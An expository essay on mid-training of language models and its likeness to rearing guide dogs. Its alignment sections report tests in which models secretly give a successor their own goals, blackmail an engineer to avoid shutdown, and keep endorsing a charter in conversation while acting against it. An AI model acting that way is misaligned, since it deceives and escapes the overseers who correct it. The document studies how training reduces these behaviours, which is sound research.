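Watts and colleagues provide further evidence by varying the length of the decay in models with 60 million weights. Decay over the last 20% of training gave the best model before fine-tuning, but decay over the last 5%, the shortest they tried, gave the best balance between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. This may help explain why the small models in the overtraining study became fragile even though they all ended at a learning rate of zero. Their decay lasted the whole run, so longer training also meant a longer decay.

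Watts and colleagues also tried to make a model less fragile late in pretraining. They took a model with a billion weights that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more, about 1% of the total, using a method that looks for flatter regions of the loss and needs roughly twice the usual computation per step. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model lost 31% less of its earlier performance than one that had finished pretraining with the standard method. A short stage at the end of pretraining can therefore substantially affect how much earlier performance a model keeps after post-training, even when the data are the same.

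## Mid-training in language models, 2024 to 2026

Developers who lower the learning rate near the end of pretraining usually also change the data, cutting back on ordinary web text and adding mathematics, code and questions with worked answers. Since 2024, many have called this mid-training because it comes between pretraining and post-training. Mathematics and code would probably help a model at any point in training, so the harder question is whether they have an additional effect when added at this stage.

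### What the term covers

The name "mid-training" seems to have come from industry. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces it, secondhand, to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. The practice is slightly older. Mo and colleagues list MiniCPM, a family of small models from April 2024 that were trained on about 1 trillion tokens of general text and then on 20 billion tokens of better data.

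Developers soon used "mid-training" to mean different things. In *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that it meant adding long documents and more languages for phi-3.5, shifting the data in a controlled way for Yi-Lightning, and lowering the learning rate while using a new data mixture for OLMo 2.

In most later definitions, mid-training uses less data than pretraining and more than post-training. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) add that mid-training must keep some general text in the mixture. They report that it takes up 2% to 20% of training, depending on the model.

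Developers use fairly similar data for mid-training. They keep some web text but filter it more strictly, and add mathematics, code, and instructions paired with good responses. Other language models generate much of this material. Mo and colleagues report that SmolLM2, a small open model, trained on 1 trillion tokens of 58% web text, 24% code, 14% mathematics and 4% synthetic textbooks. Developers often add long documents last. SmolLM2 trained on another 75 billion tokens, 40% of them from long documents, which raised the amount of text it could process at once from about 2,000 tokens to 8,000.

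The general text helps preserve what the model learned earlier in training. Tu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models trained only on synthetic data produced more made-up facts and scored lower on knowledge tests.

OLMo 2's developers published their data and methods, so the length of each training stage is well documented. Pretraining used about 5 trillion tokens. The developers then ran mid-training three separate times on the version with 7 billion weights, each time on 50 billion tokens in a different random order, and averaged the three sets of weights. Each run was about 1% as long as pretraining. These figures predate Olmo 3, which succeeded OLMo 2 in 2025.

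### A bridge to fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the special data by training models from scratch. The models had 70 million to 1 billion weights, and each trained on 128 billion tokens. The comparison models used only C4, a large collection of web text. For the others, one special collection replaced part of the web text from a certain point in training onward.

| Special data | Share of the mixture | Tokens of web text before it began |
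|---|---|---|
| Code in many programming languages | 20% | 12.6 billion |
| Mathematics | 12% | About 42 billion |
| Instructions with responses | 5% | About 84 billion |
| General knowledge questions and dialogue | 20% | About 84 billion |
| Better-filtered web text | 20% | About 84 billion |

Training on the smaller collections started later to avoid repeating text, which makes it hard to compare types of data. The code model trained on roughly 23 billion tokens of code and the instruction model on about 2 billion tokens of instructions, so the weak results for instructions may partly reflect the smaller amount of data.

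The researchers then fine-tuned each model on a small set of Python code, school mathematics problems, science questions or general instructions. They measured each model's loss on the new task and on C4. A higher loss on C4 would indicate that the model had forgotten more of its general training. The table gives the main results for the largest model, averaged over five fine-tuning runs.

| Fine-tuned on | Special data in mid-training | Loss on the new task | Loss on web text |
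|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | None | 2.174 | 3.075 |
| Python code | Code | 1.888 | 3.070 |
| Python code | Mathematics | 2.175 | 3.057 |
| Mathematics problems | None | 0.942 | 3.134 |
| Mathematics problems | Code | 0.927 | 3.158 |
| Mathematics problems | Mathematics | 0.851 | 3.018 |

A loss of 2.174 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 11%, and a loss of 1.888 means about 15%. Code in mid-training therefore helped noticeably with Python, and mathematics helped to a smaller extent with mathematics problems. Neither helped much with the other subject. For science questions and general instructions, no mixture changed the loss by more than 0.02.

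The most helpful mixtures had tokens that resembled the fine-tuning data more closely than web text did. In the smallest model, the correlation between how much closer the resemblance was and how much the model improved was 0.87. Liu and colleagues describe mid-training as a bridge because it moves the model part of the way toward the new material before fine-tuning begins.

The effect on forgetting was less consistent. In the model with 410 million weights, mid-training on code lowered the web-text loss after Python fine-tuning from 5.03 to 4.61. In the largest model, mid-training on code made almost no difference, but mid-training on mathematics still reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics problems.

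Liu and colleagues also derive an upper limit on forgetting. Let J_P be the loss on general text, J_T the loss on the new task and θ₀ the weights when fine-tuning starts. With a small enough learning rate η,

increase in J_P ≤ −η Σ (∇J_P · ∇J_T) + ηL (J_T(θ₀) − J_T*)

The sum runs over the steps of fine-tuning. It lowers the limit when the two gradients point in similar directions, so that an update for the new task also helps with general text. In the last term, L is a cap on how quickly the gradient of J_P can change, and J_T* is the lowest possible loss on the new task. If mid-training halved the gap between the model's starting loss and that minimum, it would halve this term. But lowering the limit doesn't guarantee less forgetting, and the formula assumes plain gradient descent, which is simpler than the method used to train the models.

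### Mixing early or switching late

If mid-training acts as a bridge, a gradual change should work better than an abrupt one. Liu and colleagues tested this in their two smallest models by comparing mid-training with continued pretraining, in which they replaced all the web text with code or mathematics. The table gives the results for the model with 160 million weights.

| Training before fine-tuning | Loss on Python | Web-text loss after Python | Loss on mathematics | Web-text loss after mathematics |
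|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 2.314 | 5.254 | 1.163 | 5.308 |
| Mid-training with a mixture | 2.134 | 5.079 | 1.114 | 5.230 |
| Continued pretraining on one subject | 2.219 | 5.369 | 1.159 | 5.326 |

Mid-training on the mixture produced better results on every measure than continued pretraining, even though continued pretraining gave the model about 45 billion tokens of code, roughly twice as much.

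The two methods also differed in timing. The mixture with code began after 12.6 billion tokens, when the learning rate was at its peak. The switch to pure code came at 83 billion tokens, when the rate had fallen to about a third of its peak by the published schedule. For mathematics, the switch came at 105 billion tokens, when the rate was down to about a tenth. The mixture may have worked better because it kept some general text, because it began earlier, or because the code and mathematics were added while the learning rate was still high enough to change the weights a lot. A fair comparison would start both methods at the same point.

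Another experiment varied both the starting point and the share of code. An 80% share worked best when code started early, but did much worse than 10% when code started at 105 billion tokens. Adding more code did not make up for a late start. Results got worse from 10% code starting at 42 billion tokens to 20% at 63 billion and 30% at 84 billion, although the total amount of code rose from about 9 billion tokens to 13 billion.

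This is good evidence that the amount of special data isn't the only thing that matters. Liu and colleagues suggest a "plasticity window," a period when the model can still adapt easily. But the learning rate fell from about 85% of its peak to about 32% across those three starting points, and in the mathematics experiments in the previous section, the best timing reversed when the rate stayed constant. Until someone repeats the code experiment with a constant rate, the window could simply be the part of the run when the learning rate is high.

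The code mixture also fits the idea of an intermediate stage only loosely. It started about a tenth of the way through training and continued to the end, so it lasted about nine times as long as the stage before it. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, mid-training is normally shorter than pretraining.

### Why Llama and Qwen responded differently

Mid-training can also affect how well reinforcement learning works. Wang and colleagues trained two base models of similar size, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, with the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Qwen's correct answers gradually got longer, and its scores rose on both easy and hard tests. Llama typically opened with an empty answer box and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. Its scores barely improved, and on one set of school problems they fell.

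The researchers suspected that the models' earlier training was responsible. Neither company has published enough about its data to check this, so the researchers instead gave Llama 20 billion tokens of mid-training on different data mixtures, followed by the same reinforcement learning.

The quality of the mathematics strongly affected the results. The web collection MegaMath-Web-Pro led to large gains after reinforcement learning, while FineMath-4plus, another web collection, led to small gains and did not fix the repetition problem. Long worked solutions that included checking and backtracking also raised scores, but they made the later training unstable, with sudden drops in performance. Short solutions helped only after the researchers made ordinary instructions and responses 1% of the mixture.

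One possible reason is how this kind of reinforcement learning works. For each problem, the model generated 16 answers, and training made the better ones more likely. If every answer is wrong, the model learns little from the problem. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has only a 28% chance of getting at least one correct answer in 16 tries, while one that solves it 20% of the time has a 97% chance. Modest preparation could therefore greatly increase how much the model can learn in the next stage. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

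They then scaled up the method, training Llama models on 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate and another 20 billion while the rate fell, with separate versions for short solutions, long solutions and both. After reinforcement learning, these models performed about as well as Qwen2.5 models of the same size. Longer mid-training improved the final results even when test scores had barely risen before reinforcement learning. Similarly, the models without learning-rate decay had looked worse until they were fine-tuned.

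This is strong evidence that the base model's preparation affects what reinforcement learning can achieve, but it doesn't show that the preparation has to happen during mid-training. The researchers didn't try adding the same mathematics earlier in pretraining, and Qwen may have done well because its developers had included similar material throughout pretraining.

### Stories about well-behaved AI

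The same methods can test whether early material affects how a model behaves, as well as what it can do. Language models train on a great deal of writing about AI, including stories in which it deceives people or seizes power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether this writing makes models more likely to act the same way. (Researchers call a model aligned if it behaves as its developers intend, and misaligned if it doesn't.)

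The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. One version used ordinary data, and another used data with most discussion of AI removed. Two more used ordinary data plus synthetic news articles, stories and research papers about AI systems in difficult situations. The AI behaved well in one version's synthetic documents and badly in the other's. These documents made up about 1% of the tokens.

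The test had 4,174 questions, each offering a good and a bad course of action. For example, a model designing its successor could make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations from 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from textbook material that the researchers had kept out of those documents.

| Training data | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, textbook questions |
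|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

These figures are from before post-training. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the ordinary model had only a weak preference for the good option. Training on the documents about well-behaved AI made this preference much stronger, and the effect carried over to the textbook questions.

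Every model then received the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses. Afterwards, when the test included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time, while the model trained on the positive documents did so 9% of the time. However, the test only required picking one of two written options, which is much easier than behaving well during a long task, and the researchers trained only one model of each kind.

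### Early, middle and late placement

Tice and colleagues also varied when the positive documents appeared. Some models received them throughout training, some only during mid-training, and some only in an extra billion tokens of training at the end. Before post-training, later placement had a larger effect. After post-training, the model that had received them throughout chose badly 13.2% of the time, and the one that had received them only at the end did so 15.2% of the time. The first model had trained on 5.5 billion tokens of these documents and the second on about 500 million.

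Late placement was therefore much more efficient, and a two-point gap between single models is too small to show that either approach worked better. However, the experiment can't show whether the early documents had any effect. The model that received them throughout also received them during mid-training, so the last 500 million tokens of them may have produced most of the effect. Testing this would require a model that received 500 million tokens of them near the start and none later.

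Surprisingly, the model that was given the negative documents throughout training behaved better after post-training than the ordinary one. When the documents appeared late in training, some of the damage remained after post-training. Long exposure may have helped the model recognize bad behavior, which made it easier for post-training to remove. But the models given the documents late were also trained on much less of this material, so the difference might not be due to timing.

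Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the starting point more directly in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They introduced safety material at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. This material included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and examples of refusing harmful requests. Before it was introduced, a model trained only on text that was already safe. All the models had the same post-training.

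In ordinary use, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, both before and after post-training. After further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, which can weaken a model's refusals, starting at about 20% worked best. But starting at 0% worked best with a search method that drops possible continuations if the model predicts they will lead to harmful text. That method relies on a warning tag in the training data, and starting earlier gave the model more practice with the tag.

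Models that started earlier trained on more safety material but were not always safer, so quantity alone can't explain the results. The best time to start depended on how the researchers used the finished model. The error ranges they give for ordinary use appear to reflect random variation in the model's answers, not in training, so another set of training runs might rank starting at 20% and at 60% differently.

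### What reinforcement learning leaves in place

Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning to teach reasoning, which is now a large part of post-training for leading models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a test that included this step. The researchers took a model about the size of the company's o4-mini and trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the positive documents and another on as many tokens of the negative ones. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then learned to reason about mathematics, code and similar problems, with no safety training.

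The copies still ranked in the expected order on the original two-choice questions, but the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the positive and negative copies usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither kind of document. The three copies had similar average scores on tasks in which the model acted as an agent. The negative documents produced better behavior on one test of concern for human well-being. The researchers suggest that reading about misbehavior of any kind may make the subject more prominent to the model, which would also fit the odd result from the smaller models.

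Anthropic had more success with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained base models on text about the constitution that sets out the intended values and character of Claude, the company's model. They added fictional stories in which an AI behaved well and explained its reasons. Training on the largest set of documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a test where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. None of the stories specifically targeted blackmail.

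The researchers also trained several versions of a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning. The versions that had trained on the constitution documents stayed ahead throughout. This is encouraging, but the reinforcement learning itself rewarded harmless behavior, so it reinforced what the documents taught. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, which gave the model no particular reason to keep its earlier tendencies. The documents and tests also differed, so the two results don't contradict each other.

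In a June 2026 update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing model spec midtraining on Gemini 3 Flash. In this method, a model trains on documents about its intended values before it sees example conversations. The team's documents described a world where Gemini already had the desired traits. Midtraining improved behavior on most of the team's tests but not all, while fine-tuning on example conversations helped on every test. Midtraining often added to the benefit of fine-tuning. The early versions could list the intended traits but didn't reliably act on them.

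### A motive that 164 examples reversed

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which these effects fail. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers that follow a charter of rules based on fairness, and others on documents about dispatchers that choose the cheapest crew. The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion weights and was trained on 190 million tokens in this stage.

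After general instruction training, each model learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the charter and the price pointed to the same crew, so the examples were consistent with either motive. The researchers then tested the models on cases where the two motives conflicted. In a second version, they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that followed the opposite motive.

| Documents in mid-training | Choice measured | All examples fit both motives | 2% of examples favor the opposite motive |
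|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | Crew the charter requires | 90% | 13% |
| Low cost | Cheapest crew | 92% | 46% |

Mid-training clearly determined how the model interpreted ambiguous examples. But the 164 contrary examples, which totaled fewer than 100,000 tokens, outweighed a set of documents about 2,000 times as large. The model that now chose the cheapest crews still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

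The reversal is less surprising than it seems from the sizes alone. Once the contrary examples are included, "choose the cheapest crew" fits all 8,192 examples, while "follow the charter" fits only 98% of them. Fine-tuning rewards a model for fitting every example, so it favors the first rule. On this reading, mid-training supplies a default that applies where post-training gives no guidance. That could still be valuable, since developers can't demonstrate the right behavior in every situation, but a few careless examples could undo it.

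The default also only partly filled gaps in the fine-tuning examples. When those examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, mid-training raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-weight model's from 26% to 37%. The gain was smaller when the mid-training documents described those two rules without showing them in use.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. In another model, the charter documents raised charter-following by about 34 points after ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew. Most of these results come from one training run per condition, and the task is artificial. Baines and colleagues point out that leading companies may have better methods than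 the public ones copied in the study.

### A separate stage or more of the same training

Tu and colleagues argue that mid-training is a distinct stage. They distinguish it from continued pretraining because it deliberately keeps some of the original data, continues the earlier learning-rate schedule and prepares the model for the next stage. It may also change the model itself, for example to let it handle longer documents.

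The results for Llama support part of this view, because mid-training changed how the model responded to the next stage in ways that earlier tests didn't predict. Google DeepMind's experience also suggests that the order of training stages matters. The team struggled with severe losses of ability, and suspects that starting from a model that had finished only pretraining helped. Training on documents after post-training seemed to erase skills such as using software tools. The team didn't test this systematically, though.

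The opposing view is that mid-training is just more training on different data. The model still learns by predicting the next token, and its weights change by the same rule. Liu and colleagues treat continued pretraining as mid-training with the share of general text set to zero, so in their view the two differ in degree. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on documents about compassion. It calls this method mid-training but also "mechanically equivalent" to fine-tuning on synthetic documents.

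Even the supposedly defining features of mid-training vary. Tu and colleagues expect it to continue the earlier learning-rate schedule, but Tice and colleagues raised the rate again when mid-training began. Liu and colleagues compared the internal activity of models with and without mid-training on code. The final layer of the mid-trained models changed less during fine-tuning, but the two kinds of model were very similar afterwards.

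Good data can also work well after mid-training. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model, Claude Sonnet 4, on 3 million tokens of conversations in which it advised people facing ethical dilemmas. The model's rate of misconduct across three tests fell from 22% to about 1%. The blackmail experiment used a different model and test, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that values must be in place before post-training.

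The second view fits the current evidence better. The data mixture, the learning rate and the training that follows all clearly matter, but no experiment has found a point in the middle of training at which a model becomes unusually receptive for reasons other than these. Developers have a simpler reason to work at this stage, which is that repeating it takes less computing than repeating a full run. A full training run for one of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. Mid-training used a tenth as many tokens as pretraining, so a team could repeat it with new documents in roughly 2,000 hours.

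## Whether mid-training resembles the rearing of a dog

Low cost is a good practical reason to intervene in the middle of training, but it doesn't make mid-training a kind of upbringing. People have compared training machines with bringing up children since 1950. Nobody seems to have compared mid-training with rearing a guide dog or any other working animal, so that comparison has to rest on analyzing the evidence about each.

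### From the child machine to "model raising"

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) thought it would take too long to program an adult mind directly, so he suggested building something like a child's mind and educating it. He listed three things that produce an adult mind: its state at birth, its education, and "other experience, not to be described as education." But he divided the problem of building the machine into only two parts, the child program and its education, and did not explain why he left out the other experience.

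Much of what guide dog researchers study is experience that isn't meant to teach a puppy anything, such as its dam standing up to nurse or a stranger frightening it in the street.

Later writers disagree about which part of a network's training corresponds to childhood. *The curious case of developmental BERTology* (2020) compares a network's architecture, and largely its initial weights, to genes, and its training on data to experience. *Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) points out that evolution gives an animal innate behavior and limits what it can learn, while a network usually starts from random weights. Training from scratch may therefore be more like evolution than like an adult learning something new. Mid-training could be a model's first individual experience if pretraining is its evolution, but it comes later in childhood if pretraining is its infancy.

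Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024), in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, compare human infancy to the training of a foundation model. They note that a human baby's brain is fairly mature at birth, yet babies take about a year to walk. They propose that babies spend the helpless months learning general patterns from what they see and hear, without yet acting on them, and that this makes later learning more efficient.

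Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu (2025), in *‘Helpless’ infants are active, goal-directed agents*, reply that babies act from the start. Within weeks, babies cry to attract an adult, and between two and five months they begin making sounds to get a response. Zettersten and colleagues also argue that if a long helpless period improves learning, babies who walk early should learn less well later, but early walkers tend to develop language earlier. That correlation is weak evidence because some babies may simply develop faster in every way, so the stronger objection is that babies act on their surroundings.

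*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) makes the proposal closest to rearing a language model. It proposes rewriting the pretraining text as the experiences of a single "I," ordering it from simple to complex, and including the desired values from the first token. A model might read simple definitions of honesty first, then historical cases of corruption, and later difficult ethical dilemmas. The paper suggests that by the time post-training begins, it may already be too late for deep alignment.

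Aydin and colleagues offer no experiments, and they caution against relying too much on intuitions that treat models like people. Later evidence doesn't support a window that closes early. Tice and colleagues found that documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect even when they appeared only at the end of base training. The proposal by Aydin and colleagues also gives little support to the idea that mid-training is a form of rearing, since it would start forming a model's values long before mid-training.

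*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) directly compared animals and networks in matched surroundings. The study used results from 35 chicks that hatched in darkness. Each chick spent its first week alone in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one that turned through 60 degrees on a screen. In the second week, the chicks could recognize the object from 11 new ranges of viewpoint. The researchers built a virtual copy of the chamber, recorded 10,000 images for each rearing condition, and trained networks on them. The networks also learned to recognize the object from new angles.

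This is good evidence that an animal and a network can learn similar skills from similar images. But the chicks had no caregiver, and the experiment had no intermediate stage of training. The starting points also differed. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) notes that waves of activity in the retina help organize an animal's visual system before birth, and that machine-learning systems normally have no such phase.

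Other comparisons are about how people should treat AI in general. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) describes Brian Christian's argument that alignment methods have become more like caregiving as developers moved from hand-coding behavior to training AI on human demonstrations and preferences. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) discusses a comparison of today's narrow AI with small children, human-level AI with teenagers and superintelligence with adults. It calls the analogy imprecise but agrees that control should loosen as AI develops. Neither comparison identifies a stage in a single model's training that corresponds to a puppy's first year.

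### Four tests for an intermediate stage

A useful comparison needs criteria that either a dog or a model could fail. These four seem reasonable:

| Test | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The stage acts on the individual and not on its inheritance | Learners with the same inheritance turn out differently after different versions of the stage |
| It changes what later training achieves | Learners improve by different amounts during identical later training |
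| Its effect depends on timing | The same experience has a different effect at another time |
| Later training does not erase it | The difference survives ordinary training that isn't meant to remove it |

A dam or a raiser can't change which genes a puppy received, so rearing acts on the individual. It is harder to show that rearing caused a particular difference between dogs. The trial of extra socialization provided fairly good evidence of causation because it split litters at random, whereas the studies of maternal style could not separate the effects of care from those of genes.

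Mid-training passes this test more easily, because developers can give different data to identical copies of a checkpoint. Afterward, experience and inheritance become harder to distinguish. If a company releases a mid-trained model and others fine-tune copies of it, every copy starts with the effects of mid-training in its weights. A guide dog can't pass on its upbringing so directly, although a dam's upbringing may affect how she treats her litter.

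Comparing final results is not enough to show that a stage changes what later training achieves. A puppy that already sits on command may finish obedience lessons ahead of the others without having learned any faster. No randomized trial has shown that rearing changes either a guide dog's final result or how much it learns from an instructor.

The evidence for models is much better. Longer mid-training improved Llama's results after reinforcement learning even when it had barely changed them beforehand. Yano and colleagues found a clearer case in two 8-billion-weight models that had the same pretraining and the same mid-training data. The model whose learning rate was lowered during mid-training scored 2.1 points higher than the other before fine-tuning, but 2.5 points lower afterward. So mid-training can affect later learning through how it changes the weights, as well as through the material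 it covers.

The 1961 field experiment, in which puppies first met people at different ages, provides some evidence that timing matters in dogs. The evidence about mothering is less clear. Chastant reports that puppies separated from their mother at 30 to 40 days were more fearful, reacted more to noise and barked more than puppies separated at 60 days. But the puppies separated earlier also had less mothering in total, so the difference may not be due to their age at separation.

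Experiments on models have a similar problem, because adding data earlier gives a model more time to benefit from it, even if the model is no more receptive at that point. When Liu and colleagues added code to the training data after 12.6 billion tokens, the model soon had an advantage on Python, but the code didn't reduce how much web text the model forgot during fine-tuning until about 42 billion tokens. Timing matters for models, but the best time also depends on the learning rate.

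The last test needs a fair definition of later training. A few bad experiences might make a well-reared dog afraid of traffic, but its rearing could still have had a lasting effect. The benefits in the socialization trial were still present at eight months, but nobody has shown that they last through guide training.

Testing only once can also be misleading. Chastant describes Labradors with low birth weight whose early physical differences had disappeared by one month of age. As adults, 70% of them were overweight or obese, compared with 47% of the others. The example concerns body weight, and the cause probably began in the womb, but it shows that an early difference can seem to disappear and still affect the adult.

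The evidence on lasting effects in models is mixed. The 164 contrary examples that reversed a model's motive are a harsh test because they directly opposed what mid-training had taught. Baines and colleagues also ran a gentler test. They invented a version of the Python programming language with odd rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons, and mid-trained models on documents about it. They then fine-tuned the models on examples that showed four of the rules and left out four others. As fine-tuning went on, the models followed the omitted rules less often. Later training can therefore weaken the effects of mid-training even when it doesn't target them.

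### How both stages can prepare a learner

The best argument that mid-training resembles the rearing of a dog is that both can make later training more productive without teaching the final job. A puppy raiser takes the dog into shops and onto buses so that it may be calm enough to learn when an instructor starts teaching it to guide. The instructor can praise a good road crossing only if the dog makes one, and a dog that panics near traffic may never do so.

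Reinforcement learning has much the same limitation, because it can't reinforce correct answers that a model never produces. In both cases, a small improvement beforehand could greatly increase what the learner gains from the next stage.

This likeness is useful because it suggests judging a stage by how the dog or model does after later training. Guide dog schools, for example, could measure how quickly dogs from different rearing programs learn harness work, as well as how many graduate. The likeness can hold even if a dog's brain and a language model work differently.

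The argument has two weaknesses. First, the evidence that preparation affects later training comes from experiments for models but mostly from observation for guide dogs, so the comparison relies on a claim about dogs that still needs testing. Second, preparation is not unique to the middle stage, since pretraining prepares a model for mid-training and breeding for calmness may prepare a puppy for almost everything that follows.

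### What a puppy has that a model lacks

Every stage of a model's training changes its weights in much the same way, but a puppy may also learn by similar processes at different ages, so this alone doesn't settle whether mid-training resembles rearing. The more important difference is that a puppy's brain develops largely on its own schedule. Chastant reports that it keeps maturing until at least 36 weeks of age, as nerve cells form connections and gain insulation.

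Some models change in a way that looks a little like this. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes mid-training on about 1.9 trillion tokens, during which the amount of text the models can process at once rises from 32,000 tokens to 128,000 and then 512,000. But the engineers chose when to make each change, and they chose to introduce agentic data, which help a model carry out tasks, during mid-training instead of saving them for post-training. A guide dog school has much less freedom. It can decide when puppies meet strangers, but it can't postpone the weeks when puppies most easily get used to them.

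A model also has no mother to respond to what it does. A dam has her own temperament and hormones, gets tired, and may come back to the pool if a puppy cries. During mid-training, a model normally receives the same next document whatever it predicted for the last one. Zettersten and colleagues make the same objection to comparing infancy with pretraining, because a network "passively forms statistical representations" while a baby's actions change what it experiences.

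Reinforcement learning is less passive than mid-training, because the model learns from its own answers. In this respect, post-training resembles rearing more than mid-training does, which makes it harder to match the stages by their order.

Croeser and Eckersley (2019) offer a possible reply in *Theories of Parenting and Their Application to Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that developers can act as parents even when a model doesn't learn by interacting with its surroundings, by observing how it behaves, changing the data or the training, and training it again. The developers are responding to a learner, but their response often affects only the next version. Turing compared that kind of experimenting to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. The equivalent in a guide dog school would be closer to revising the program for next year's puppies than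 to comforting a puppy that is frightened now.

The order of the stages is also less fixed in a model than in a dog. In one experiment, Baines and colleagues mid-trained a base model, calculated how much each weight had changed, and added those changes to a version that had already finished post-training. The added changes still made the model follow the charter more often after further fine-tuning. The effects of rearing one puppy can't be added to a different dog that is already fully trained.

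Mid-training differs too much from the rearing of puppies for findings about puppies to predict how it will work. Even if twelve weeks turned out to be a crucial age for a Labrador, that would not indicate the best point to introduce mathematics to a model. The comparison is more useful for suggesting experiments.

### Vertical nursing and harder training data

Very little supports a parallel between vertical nursing and harder training data beyond the fact that both involve difficulty. The parallel would be that puppies that have to reach for milk might become more persistent, just as models that train on difficult material might become better at solving problems.

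The claim about dogs in this parallel is itself only a hypothesis, drawn from 21 litters at The Seeing Eye, and Chastant also presents it as a hypothesis.

The results for models don't show a general benefit from difficulty either. Putting easy text first often sped up training. The long worked solutions that helped Llama contained different information from short ones, so we can't attribute their effect to difficulty alone.

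The two kinds of difficulty also work differently. A puppy that can't reach the milk stays hungry until it tries something else or its mother lies down. A model in mid-training gets the correct next token after every prediction, however bad, so it doesn't have to keep trying, although a hard passage may produce a larger loss and a larger update. Reinforcement learning on difficult problems would be a closer match, because the reward depends on success.

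A proper test for models would compare easy and hard mid-training data that cover the same subjects in the same number of tokens, followed by identical post-training. Even if the hard data produced better models, that would not be evidence that puppies benefit from vertical nursing.

### Two checkpoints and four branches

The comparison with dogs does suggest a good experiment. Researchers can do something like cross-fostering with a model's pretraining and mid-training.

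Suppose researchers have two pretrained checkpoints, A and B. They make two copies of each, then train one copy on more general text and the other on the same number of tokens with extra mathematics. All four copies get the same learning rates and post-training. The table shows invented scores on a final mathematics test.

| | General text | Extra mathematics | Gain from mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
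| Checkpoint A | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Checkpoint B | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| B's lead over A | 10 points | 2 points | |

The average effect of the extra mathematics is (20 + 12) / 2 = 16 points. The average effect of origin, meaning the checkpoint a branch started from, is (10 + 2) / 2 = 6 points in favor of B.

The interaction is the difference between the two gains, 20 − 12 = 8 points. It measures how much the effect of mid-training depends on the checkpoint. With no interaction, B would also have gained 20 points and reached 70%. B may have gained less because its pretraining had already included more mathematics, leaving less room for improvement.

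With only two of the four branches, A with general text and B with extra mathematics, researchers would see a gap of 22 points and could not tell how much came from each cause. Studies of dams that rear their own puppies have the same problem. Cross-fostering separates the causes less cleanly than the model experiment does, because littermates, unlike copies of a checkpoint, are not identical.

Testing the branches before post-training would show whether mid-training changed how much they learned from post-training. If A's two branches scored 10% and 12% then, only 2 points of the final 20-point gap existed before post-training. The other 18 arose because one branch improved more than the other during post-training.

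Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used a similar design one stage later. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instructions. They ran each combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the data, and measured 32 biases in the models' decisions, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in a question.

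Models built from the same pretrained model had more similar biases than models that shared only their instructions. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 and by instructions 0.028, on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how well groups separate. Both scores are close to zero, so even the better grouping separated the models only weakly. The pretrained models, OLMo and T5, differ in architecture as well as pretraining data, so the effect of the pretrained model can't be attributed to the data alone. A comparison of Llama and Mistral models gave a similar result.

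Itzhak and colleagues also found that some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another, so a single run of each branch could be misleading. If scores for repeated runs in the invented example had a standard deviation of 3 points, one run per branch would give a standard error of 3 points for the average effect of mathematics and 6 points for the interaction. The 16-point effect would be clear, but the 8-point interaction could easily be due to chance. Five runs per branch would give about an 80% chance of detecting an interaction that large.

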